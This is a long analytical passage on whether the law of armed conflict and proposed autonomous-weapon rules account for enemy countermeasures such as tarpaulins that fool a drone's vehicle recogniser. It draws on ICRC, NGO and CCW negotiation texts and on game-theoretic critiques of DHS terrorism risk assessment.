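The two phrases can be consistent if the officer first lists the circumstances he can reasonably foresee and then checks every strike that could happen in them. On a farm road he can foresee covered trucks from the first day, because farmers cover their loads. But he can't foresee that the drone will mistake them for troop carriers unless somebody has tested for it. On this reading, the rule would place the most responsibility on the people who decided what to test. Once reports of burnt-out farm trucks arrive, the officer can no longer claim that he couldn't foresee the mistake.

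The ICRC uses softer language in its recommendations for a new treaty, which would require users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". That makes the milder reading the more plausible one, but the ICRC doesn't quantify reasonable certainty, just as the Pentagon hasn't quantified the "sufficient confidence" in its directive.

### Bans for some weapons, limits for the rest

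The resulting proposal has two tiers. The aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026. The table shows what each rule would mean for the drone.

| Tier | Proposed rule | Consequence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain | A ban, if reviewers decide that nobody can explain how the recogniser chooses |
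| Ban | Weapons that target people directly | None, because it looks for vehicles |
| Limit | Attack only objects that are military by nature | It may attack troop carriers but not farm trucks that soldiers have borrowed |
| Limit | Restrict the area, the duration and the number of strikes | Short flights over one stretch of road, a few drones at a time |
| Limit | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | No flights over a road that farmers are using |
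| Limit | Let a person supervise, step in and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible | An operator with a veto or, failing that, a device that destroys or disables the drone |

Keeping the drone away from civilians would be the most effective protection against the tarpaulins, because the drone can't be tricked into killing a farmer who isn't there. This is true even of tricks nobody has thought of yet. The protection fails if the army is wrong about who is on the road, or if the enemy sends a truck in after the launch, so it works best with short flights. It also makes the drone much less useful, because the army bought it to search roads that farmers use.

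Most armies already accept limits like these. They mainly use autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles or to attack radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present and with an operator watching.

The ICRC's main precedent is landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine works predictably, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but the soldier who lays it can't know who that will be. States agreed on restrictions in 1980 and added fencing, monitoring and time limits in 1996. A year later most of them decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The comparison is weaker for a drone that flies for ten minutes, because a mine can wait for years. The ICRC admits that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential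 adversaries do.

Governments have taken up only part of the proposal. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Geneva talks under a 1980 weapons convention, the ICRC welcomed a draft ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and its writers had dropped an earlier clause confining attacks to objects that are military by nature. In November 2026 the governments gave the experts two more years to develop a text and left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

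### What the campaign groups add

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 organisations that it helped to found, base their case on "meaningful human control". In Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, predictability and reliability are only two parts of that control. Operators must also understand the system and be able to intervene, and its use must be limited by place, time and type of target. A weapon could therefore do very well in trials and still fall under the ban these groups propose.

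The report also applies human rights law, which covers policing as well as war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and the groups expect autonomous weapons to spread to police forces. A certificate based on battlefield trials would give a police chief very little evidence of whether a machine can recognise when lethal force is the last resort.

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives more concrete examples of weapons without meaningful control. They include weapons that nobody can limit to a particular area or period, and weapons whose mission settings, such as the type of target, could change during an operation without human approval. The coalition would also ban weapons that target people, even if humans control the weapons, because it believes they reduce a person to sensor data. It warned in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that diplomats'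 growing focus on legal compliance risks downplaying human control.

Better engineering can't answer the objection about sensor data, because a drone that recognised enemy soldiers without error would still reduce them to a profile. But the objection gives no reason to think that such a drone would kill more civilians than the soldiers it replaced, so it won't persuade people who judge weapons by how many civilians they kill. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people can also uphold rights and face the consequences when they don't.

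In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the Geneva experts to keep a requirement that weapons be traceable and explainable as well as predictable and reliable. Traceability and explainability matter after a mistake. If an army can't find out why its drone struck a covered truck, it can't tell whether it has fixed the fault.

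### Weapons that enemies already deceive

An army that wants the drone could answer that every weapon is less reliable in war, and that enemies deceive existing ones too. The ICRC notes that an enemy can mislead guided munitions with false GPS signals or evade them with a smoke screen, so a commander has to understand how a weapon finds its target before using it against such tricks. But the ICRC doesn't call those munitions indiscriminate. If an enemy's ability to deceive a guided bomb isn't enough to condemn it, then an enemy's ability to deceive the drone can't be enough either.

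The best response is that deception affects the bomb and the drone differently. False signals make the bomb miss a target that someone chose, whereas a tarpaulin changes what the drone attacks, anywhere along its route, and the drone then hits the wrong truck accurately. This is still a difference of degree, as the ICRC says. A drone that searches 200 metres of road for one minute, after an officer has seen a troop carrier there, isn't very different from a guided missile.

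The army could also argue again that it might fire the unguided rocket near farms if it can't use the drone there. In its advocacy paper, the ICRC replies that promoters often claim new weapons will be more humane, while recent high-technology wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a good reason to distrust the promoters. But commanders in those wars used many weapons in many ways, so we can't tell from the devastation whether the drone or the rocket would kill fewer farmers.

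### What would count as predictable

A ban on unpredictable weapons works only if someone can tell which weapons are unpredictable. The ICRC's proposals depend on this. Its working paper supports duties to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments" and to make their selection of targets "adequately predictable and reliable". To decide what is adequate, reviewers would still have to choose between an average failure rate and a worst-case one, so a ban would not settle the engineers' dispute over which to use.

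Predictability is also a poor guide to whether the drone is safe from the enemy, who can exploit predictable behaviour, as Scharre pointed out. Once the army knows about the tarpaulins, the rule against unpredictable weapons would no longer apply to that flaw. The army would need the rule against indiscriminate attacks, or the limits on where the drone flies.

It isn't clear whether the ban covers the drone. The ICRC worries about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, which doesn't apply to the drone because it does no learning in flight. But the ICRC's proposals also list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and that would include the drone however many trials it had passed.

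Earlier treaties mostly avoided this difficulty by banning features that an inspector can look for. The 1997 ban covers mines designed for a person to set off. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC used the wording for mines as a model for its proposed ban on targeting people, although a software update could turn a drone that hunts vehicles into one that hunts people. No comparable feature marks a weapon as unpredictable. The limits on area and flight time are easier to check, because engineers can build them into the drone and a tester can find out in an afternoon whether it turns back at the boundary.

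## Whether the law counts enemy interference among normal conditions of use

No treaty yet requires makers to build drones that turn back at a set boundary. A ministry's lawyers therefore have to judge a drone by existing law, which relies heavily on a weapon's normal use. They disagree about whether normal use includes enemy interference, such as handing out green tarpaulins so that the drone will strike farm trucks.

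### Three judgements about one drone

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, explains that international humanitarian law bans some weapons outright and limits how armies may use the others. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I adds a duty to check new weapons in advance. Different people therefore judge, at different times, whether a weapon is banned, whether a new weapon passes the advance check, and whether a particular use is lawful.

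| Judgement | Main rules | Who decides, and when | Conditions that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the drone is indiscriminate by nature | Article 51(4), customary law | Reviewers, before the army buys it | Normal use |
| Whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Article 36 | The same reviewers, who can attach conditions | Normal use, as they anticipate it |
| Whether this launch is lawful | Articles 51 and 57 | The officer, shortly before launch | What he knows or can feasibly find out |

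A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful everywhere, so lawyers apply that label only to weapons that nobody can aim under ordinary conditions. The standard example is the German V-2 rocket of 1944, which could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a large city.

Judges have also looked at how soldiers fired a weapon. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces under Milan Martić fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from near the limit of their 50-kilometre range, where a rocket could land a kilometre from its aiming point. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2007 that the Orkan could not hit a specific target from that distance. The same rocket would have been more accurate at closer range. But Martić's forces chose the range themselves, whereas the enemy decides how many trucks have tarpaulins.

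On the invented figures, the drone isn't indiscriminate by nature. It strikes civilians in 1 of every 1,000 uses in clear air, and if the enemy covers every truck in one district, an officer can still use it accurately in the next. It would come close to being indiscriminate by nature only if the army had to expect an error rate of about 30% wherever it fought.

### What the drafters wrote about normal use

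The delegates who drafted Article 36 in the 1970s recorded that a state must examine a weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The ICRC took the same position in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, saying that a weapon should be judged by its normal use "as anticipated at the time of evaluation".

In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC said that a weapon's legality depends on both its design and how an army expects to use it on the battlefield. The ICRC told reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, and to ask whether the army can confine the foreseeable effects to the target. The guide didn't specify whether the failure rate should be an average or a worst case. The ICRC's 2025 position paper, which argues for banning unpredictable weapons, refers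 to "normal or expected circumstances" of use.

None of these phrases mentions the enemy. Under the words "at the time of evaluation", a review that was sound in 2026 doesn't become defective when the enemy invents a new trick in 2028, but the words don't settle how hard the reviewers had to look for that trick in 2026.

Some states have not accepted Article 36. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the article binds every state as customary law. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, states outside the Protocol must still assess new weapons against the rules that do bind them, although lawyers haven't settled whether this requires a formal review.

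### The case for leaving the enemy out

A lawyer who wants to keep the tarpaulins out of the review can start by arguing that "use" means what the owner does with the drone. On this reading, its normal use is to search a road for troop carriers, and what other people do to the trucks on that road isn't part of it.

He can also object that if the enemy's tricks counted as normal conditions of use, the enemy could change a weapon's legal status by finding an effective trick. Lawyers did not conclude that the Excalibur shell had become indiscriminate when Russian jamming ruined its accuracy in Ukraine. The result would be even stranger if the trick itself was illegal, since an army would lose the right to use its drone because the other side was willing to get farmers killed.

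Reviewers may also work years before a war, without knowing who the enemy will be. The officer who launches the drone does know, and Article 57 already requires him to take account of what that enemy is doing. On this view, the farmers lose no protection if the review ignores the tarpaulins, because Article 57 covers that case.

### The case for counting the enemy in

The exception for misuse helps the first lawyer less than it seems to. The drafters had in mind an owner who uses a lawful weapon unlawfully, for instance by dropping a guided bomb on a hospital. In the tarpaulin case, the drone strikes a farmer although nobody misuses it. The officer launches it on the kind of road it was built for, with the settings in the manual.

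The Protocol treats deception as an ordinary part of war. Article 37, which comes straight after the duty to review weapons, makes ruses of war lawful and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. The drafters can hardly have thought that normal use meant use against an enemy who employs neither. Putting a dummy troop carrier in an empty field is a lawful ruse, while luring drones onto farm trucks almost certainly isn't, because it works by getting civilians killed. The Protocol also anticipates illegal conduct. Under Article 51(8), an attacker keeps his duties towards civilians even when the enemy breaks the rules that protect them.

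Much then depends on what the ministry anticipates, and ministries expect a great deal of interference. They pay extra for receivers that resist jamming, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against countermeasures. If a ministry treats decoys as normal when it checks whether a drone will destroy enough troop carriers, it can't easily call them abnormal when its lawyer asks about the risk to farmers.

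The argument about an enemy who can outlaw weapons is also much weaker once the two judgements in the review are separate. It is a good reason not to label a weapon indiscriminate by nature whenever someone finds a trick. But Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", so reviewers can find the drone unlawful on roads with many covered trucks and approve it elsewhere. The enemy then restricts where the army may use the drone, which he can do to any weapon.

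Article 36 is better read as counting enemy interference among normal conditions of use, as long as this covers only interference that reviewers could reasonably anticipate, such as jamming, decoys, smoke and cheap changes to the look of a vehicle. It wouldn't include every pattern that an enemy might compute from a captured recogniser, though reviewers who know that such patterns exist should ask whether anyone has searched for them. Leaving all of this to the officer is risky because he didn't see the test results. If the review ignored tarpaulins, he may have no reason to worry about them until trucks have been destroyed.

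No international court seems to have ruled on the question, and states publish few of their weapons reviews, so there is little evidence of what they do in practice.

A 1907 treaty on naval mines, which doesn't use the word "normal", forbids anchored contact mines that don't become harmless as soon as they break loose. The rule applies whether a storm breaks the cable or an enemy minesweeper cuts it. The treaty also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after a miss, whether the crew aimed badly or the target ship turned away. A similar rule for the drone would require it to disarm itself when it runs out of time or leaves its area, whatever the reason.

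Reviews also tend to stop too early. The ICRC's 2006 guide calls for a new review when engineers modify a weapon, so the army would need one if it retrained the drone's recogniser to ignore covered trucks. But the guide doesn't clearly require another review if the army leaves the recogniser unchanged, even though the enemy's trick with tarpaulins has made the drone far more dangerous to farmers. Directive 3000.09 addresses this for most American autonomous weapons by requiring new approval when countermeasures change substantially, but that approval comes from senior officials and is separate from the legal review.

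### What the officer can foresee

Lawyers agree more readily that enemy interference counts when an officer decides whether to launch. Article 57 requires the officer to take every "feasible" precaution. A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and several states have adopted nearly the same definition for Article 57. Those circumstances plainly include the enemy's known methods of interference.

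The attacker must also weigh the civilian harm he expects. In a 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. The officer therefore can't rely on ignorance if he has an unread bulletin about tarpaulins on his desk. The case is harder if nobody in the army has inspected any wrecks. But a drone's targets are an obvious thing to check, and an army that launches 20 drones a day has many chances to do so.

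Suppose the reports show that covered trucks appear in 30% of engagements. If all the other launches destroy troop carriers, the officer should expect to hit three farm trucks for every seven carriers. A strike on a farm truck brings no military gain, so he can't justify it as the unavoidable side effect of a strike on something else. He might argue that he can weigh the seven carriers against the three trucks because the law lets him judge the attack as a whole, an interpretation that the United Kingdom recorded when it ratified the Protocol. Even if that argument holds, Article 57 requires him to have an operator look at each picture, or a scout check the road first, if either is possible.

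Before any reports arrive, the officer knows only that the enemy will try something. That can't be enough to forbid the launch, since it is true of every attack, but it is a reason to take precautions that work against any trick, such as small batches, short flights and a way to call the drone off. Once he learns about the tarpaulins, he has to take precautions against them in particular.

Investigators applied the law to a mistake of this kind after NATO pilots attacked a convoy in Kosovo on 14 April 1999. Flying at about 15,000 feet, the pilots believed the vehicles on the road from Djakovica to Prizren were Serbian military ones. Many were tractors carrying refugees, and about 70 people died. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the crews could have benefited from flying lower sooner to look at the convoy, but that neither they nor their commanders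 had been reckless enough for criminal charges. It noted that the crews stopped the attack once they suspected that civilians were present.

The committee was considering criminal charges, which require more than a breach of Article 57. But the last point matters for the drone, because if no operator is watching, nobody will learn that it is attacking a civilian truck in time to carry out the duty to call off the strike.

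### Whether states must secure their weapons

An enemy can also interfere with a weapon by hacking it. *Cybersecurity of weapon systems*, an article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* by Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel (2025), examines this under both international law and technical standards. Additional Protocol I does not mention hacking, so a legal duty to secure weapons against it has to come from broader rules.

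One argument for counting enemy interference relies on the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. If an intruder can take over the drone and send it to a market, the army can't be sure of directing it at any target. Another argument relies on the general duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians. That duty covers all military operations, including those in the weeks before an attack, so it could reasonably include keeping other people out of the drone's controls.

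States have accepted something weaker. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the 1980 weapons convention, agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing". A ministry could arguably comply by considering the danger and accepting it.

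Judging by what the Government Accountability Office reported about American weapons in 2018, a strict duty to make weapons secure would also make a large part of the world's arsenals unlawful. Governments have not concluded from such findings that these weapons are unlawful, so it is hard to argue that they believe the duty exists. A duty to take feasible steps is easier to defend and would still have some effect. One American programme fixed only one of 20 known vulnerabilities, and an army that did the same would have trouble showing that it could not feasibly have fixed the other 19.

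Such a duty fits the drone's radio link better than its camera. Feeding the drone a false satellite position is clearly data spoofing. A painted panel also gives the camera misleading data, but the panel is a real object, so a ministry could claim in good faith that it had secured the drone without testing it against any painted panels.

### What happened to "predictable" and "reliable"

The same group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked for three years on a text that might have settled some of this. The 18 December version of its *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Because the rule depends on the circumstances, it could forbid flying the drone over one road and allow it over another. An officer who knows that covered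 trucks are common on a road can anticipate the drone's effects there, but he can't limit them to military targets.

The December text was softer on preparation, saying that states "should" ensure that the right people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits "in their expected use", along with its anticipated effects "in different circumstances", through testing that includes realistic simulations. "Expected use" raises the same problem as "normal use", but "different circumstances" gives a lawyer a stronger basis for arguing that enemy interference is covered, since a road full of tarpaulins is a different circumstance from a road without them.

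The draft also required a new review when a modification significantly affected a weapon's target selection or anticipated effects, but not when the enemy changed its behavior. It didn't repeat the 2019 principle on hacking. The word "countermeasures" appeared once, in a clause that let states keep a few unlawful weapons to learn how to defend against them.

In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the experts to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the part on reviews and testing, so that its measures would become legal obligations. Belgium warned at the same session against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

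The group's draft final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July 2026, was more demanding than the December text. Paragraph 32 kept the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC regarded the two paragraphs together as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. This is a strong claim, because it implies that a state already needs a predictable and reliable weapon to obey the law.

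The final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September, left out the four words, along with earlier references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, which insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions.

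The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that measures to reduce risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, the experts also kept provisions that states should restrict an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as feasible.

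Paragraph 32 probably survived in some form. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed it on the last afternoon among the paragraphs that used the word "must", along with one on legal reviews. But the ICRC later complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons was missing despite wide support.

The loss of "reliable" may matter less to the farmers than it seems. A drone that fails once in 2,000 uses is reliable by most definitions, but the tarpaulins would still defeat it. "Predictable" and "explainable" mattered more, because they would have led armies to find out what the recogniser responds to, and so discover the tarpaulin before the enemy did. An army that had tested the drone only in rain, snow and dust could still claim to understand its effects in different circumstances.

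The chair also put on record how the group understands its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the definition as covering systems "capable of" selecting and engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The drone is therefore covered although it hunts vehicles. The group defines a weapon by its capabilities, but judging its lawfulness by what an enemy can make it do is a further step, and neither the chair's statement nor the surviving measures require it.

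Even the word "must" may have little effect, as Türkiye's statement shows. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" reflects only the duties a state already has. It would review weapons according to its own obligations and did not accept that the paragraphs state settled customary law. A Turkish reviewer could therefore leave the tarpaulins out of a review without contradicting anything Türkiye had agreed to.

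### A text by 2028

The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Governments formally endorsed the experts' work but disagreed about what to do with it. The Japanese article compares the main proposals with the result.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
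| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol, binding on states that join it | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Adopted decision | A text whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The United States favored a non-binding text, arguing that governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that delegates settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gives the agreed word as "elaborate". Either way, the experts will recommend in 2028 whether the text should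 become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this was "still open", Anews reported.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text.

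The mandate gives the experts a chance to settle what "normal" means, because they have to examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states to comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. They next meet on 1 March 2027. If they again ask armies to understand a weapon's effects "in different circumstances" without mentioning countermeasures, each ministry's lawyers will have to decide whether those circumstances include an enemy using countermeasures such as tarpaulins.

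## Whether a probability can be put on an enemy's choice

Countermeasures would be much easier for reviewers and testers to handle if each had a stable frequency. If the enemy covered 3 trucks in 100 every year, testers could add covered trucks to the expected conditions, alongside haze and fog, and account for them with the usual arithmetic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government began estimating how likely terrorists were to attack particular targets, and risk analysts argued for years about whether an enemy's choices have stable frequencies.

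The disputed formula multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasts for the Thames. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, and the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow. Such estimates can be uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 even in well-established fields, so imprecision alone isn't a reason to reject the formula for terrorism. A better objection is that attackers may change their plans in response to a new defence, whereas a higher levee doesn't affect rainfall.

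The same point applies to a weapon's average failure rate, the sum of *p(c) × f(c)*. When engineers improve the drone's performance in fog, its failure rate there, *f(c)*, falls, and the frequency of fog, *p(c)*, stays the same. But if the enemy brings about the situation, *p(c)* may also change with the design, and the improvement may push the enemy towards situations it doesn't cover.

### An assessment of 28 germs

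In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first assessment of bioterrorism, intended to guide federal spending on biodefence. The department ranked 27 natural pathogens and a drug-resistant strain of anthrax by the risk they posed in terrorists' hands. Experts estimated the probability of each branch in an event tree, a branching diagram with 18 stages. One branch might represent terrorists picking a particular target, and another their getting hold of a particular pathogen. Software multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined them with the expected casualties.

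The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had asked the National Research Council of the US National Academies to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and needlessly complicated models, and raised more basic doubts about how DHS had represented terrorists. Its chapter of recommendations, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objects that the assessment's event tree treated deliberate decisions as random events.

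Five members of the committee gave a simpler version of the argument in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine experts using the same method before September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have produced a very small risk, which officials would have ignored.

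This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because any single plot among thousands has a small probability, but the total across all the plots can still be large. The committee's stronger claim, in its draft, was that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would start from what the attacker wants, what resources he has and what he can see of the defences, and work out what he would do.

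### Two dummies

Suppose an enemy has two kinds of dummy troop carrier, one plywood and one inflatable, and an improved version of the drone mistakes either kind for a real carrier 40% of the time. So far, nine in ten dummies have been plywood. The engineers can retrain the recogniser to deal with plywood dummies alone, which cuts the error rate to 5% for plywood and leaves it at 40% for inflatables, or they can divide their effort and cut both rates to 20%.

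A fixed forecast assumes that the enemy will go on as before. If so, hardening the drone against plywood alone gives a failure rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, less than half the rate the engineers get by dividing their effort.

An enemy's best response is whatever serves him best, given what the army has done. Once the drone has been retrained to ignore most plywood dummies, his best response is to use inflatable ones, and the failure rate goes back to 40%. He doesn't need to know about the retraining to change his decoys. If he usually loses about 8 of every 20 plywood dummies to drones and then loses only 1, he'll try something else.

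The minimax choice is the option whose worst result is the least bad. For the army, that means the design with the lowest worst-case failure rate.

| What the engineers do | Enemy keeps using 90% plywood | Enemy switches to inflatables | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Harden against plywood alone | 8.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Harden against both moderately | 20% | 20% | 20% |

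The army could also harden half its drones against plywood dummies and half against inflatables. If the enemy can't tell which kind of drone is coming, either kind of dummy fools a drone 22.5% of the time, the average of 5% and 40%. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It is slightly worse here than moderate hardening, but it would be the minimax choice if moderate hardening only reduced the rate to 25%.

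Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the 2008 report, applies the same reasoning to a budget. It argues that fixed probabilities "make no sense" when an attacker can observe the defender's earlier decisions and react. In a small invented example, a defender buys the best protection he can with three units of money, after which the two worst attacks would do 8 and 7 units of damage. Splitting his emergency response evenly between them reduces both to 6.5. Minimax defences often end up balanced like this, because as long as one attack does more damage than the others, the defender gains by moving effort towards it.

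A minimax choice also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because an enemy who learned that the army had hardened the drone moderately against both dummies could not use that knowledge to gain an advantage.

But if the enemy keeps to his old habits, an army that follows minimax loses 20 drones for every 100 dummies, when it could have lost 8 or 9.

### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

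In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the bioterrorism assessment, defended the DHS approach. They wrote that a probability is always an estimate based on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may differ from the analyst's.

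A forecast of an enemy's choice can defeat itself if the enemy learns of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. If he is unsure of his own judgement, he may instead choose whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have been just as accurate, because he would have followed that too. Similarly, if a list of the countermeasures an army has tested its drones against leaked, the enemy might avoid those countermeasures because the army has prepared for them, or choose one because he trusts the army's judgement of what could work.

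Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose terrorists can attack city A with a 30% chance of success or city B with a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an unprotected city kills a million people. The defender has enough money to protect one city heavily or both lightly. Heavy protection cuts the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, and light protection cuts them to 200,000. On these odds the terrorists will attack B, so under a conventional analysis the defender should spend all the money on B.

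But the terrorists may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, they switch to A. Light protection for both cities then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection of B. The attackers in this example only have to learn something about their own plan that the defender doesn't know, and they never look at the defences.

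Brown and Cox also describe a case where the conventional answer is right. If research could change the odds only slightly, B would remain the better target whatever the terrorists learned. Protecting B alone would then save 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for protecting both.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another invented case, attackers have used two methods and differ in skill.

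| Attackers | Method A succeeded | Method B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen defences against method A. But B works better for both groups, and A looks dangerous only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An army that ranked the enemy's dummies by their record in the field could make the same mistake if the enemy's most careful crews happened to work with plywood.

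*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) had already identified a related weakness: the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, which can reverse its rankings. Suppose smoke defeats the drone 80% of the time on still days and never on windy ones, and half of all days are still. Smoke then works 40% of the time on average, and if the enemy uses it on half of all days, the formula predicts failures on 20% of days. If he also uses jamming on half of all days, and it works half the time in any weather, the formula gives 25% and ranks jamming as the greater danger. But an enemy who lays smoke on every still day and no others will defeat the drone on 40% of days.

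### The case for a number

DHS (2008) rejected the claim that it had treated terrorists like earthquakes. It said its intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they made decisions, and that their probabilities already took these into account. According to the department, Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that a single probability could do this. DHS also consulted outside experts, who disagreed about the method. It pointed out that Parnell, the committee's chairman, had been promoting his own alternative model at conferences.

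The department's best argument was that best-response models assume an implausibly clever enemy. A biological attack has many steps, and the terrorist in these models always knows which early choice will kill the most people in the end. The US government couldn't always predict that itself after a decade of modelling. In the department's view, the terrorist's own expectation of the outcome is what matters. HSToday's *Where Will They Strike Next* reports similar doubts from the researchers Bhashyam and Montibeller, who argue that doing the greatest damage isn't terrorists' only aim and that their preferences aren't stable. But unstable preferences are also a problem for a fixed forecast.

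The National Academies accepted that one of the recommended models was "very conservative", because it protects against the worst possible attack, but replied that good management does the same. The committee added that the defender will do better than the model predicts if the attacker has some other aim. This is true once defences are in place, but it doesn't help much in choosing them. The army that hardens its drone against both dummies gives up 11.5 percentage points if the enemy never intended to switch.

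The army can compare the two designs without an exact forecast. With the drone hardened against plywood alone, the failure rate is 5% plus 35% of the inflatables' share, so it stays below 20% until inflatables make up about 43% of all dummies. An intelligence officer may not know whether the share next spring will be 10% or 30%, but be quite sure that it won't reach 43%. Brown and Cox recommend a similar approach, in which the defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what he knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and applies minimax to that set. If the set runs from 10% to 30%, a drone hardened against plywood alone fails at most 15.5% of the time, so it is the better choice.

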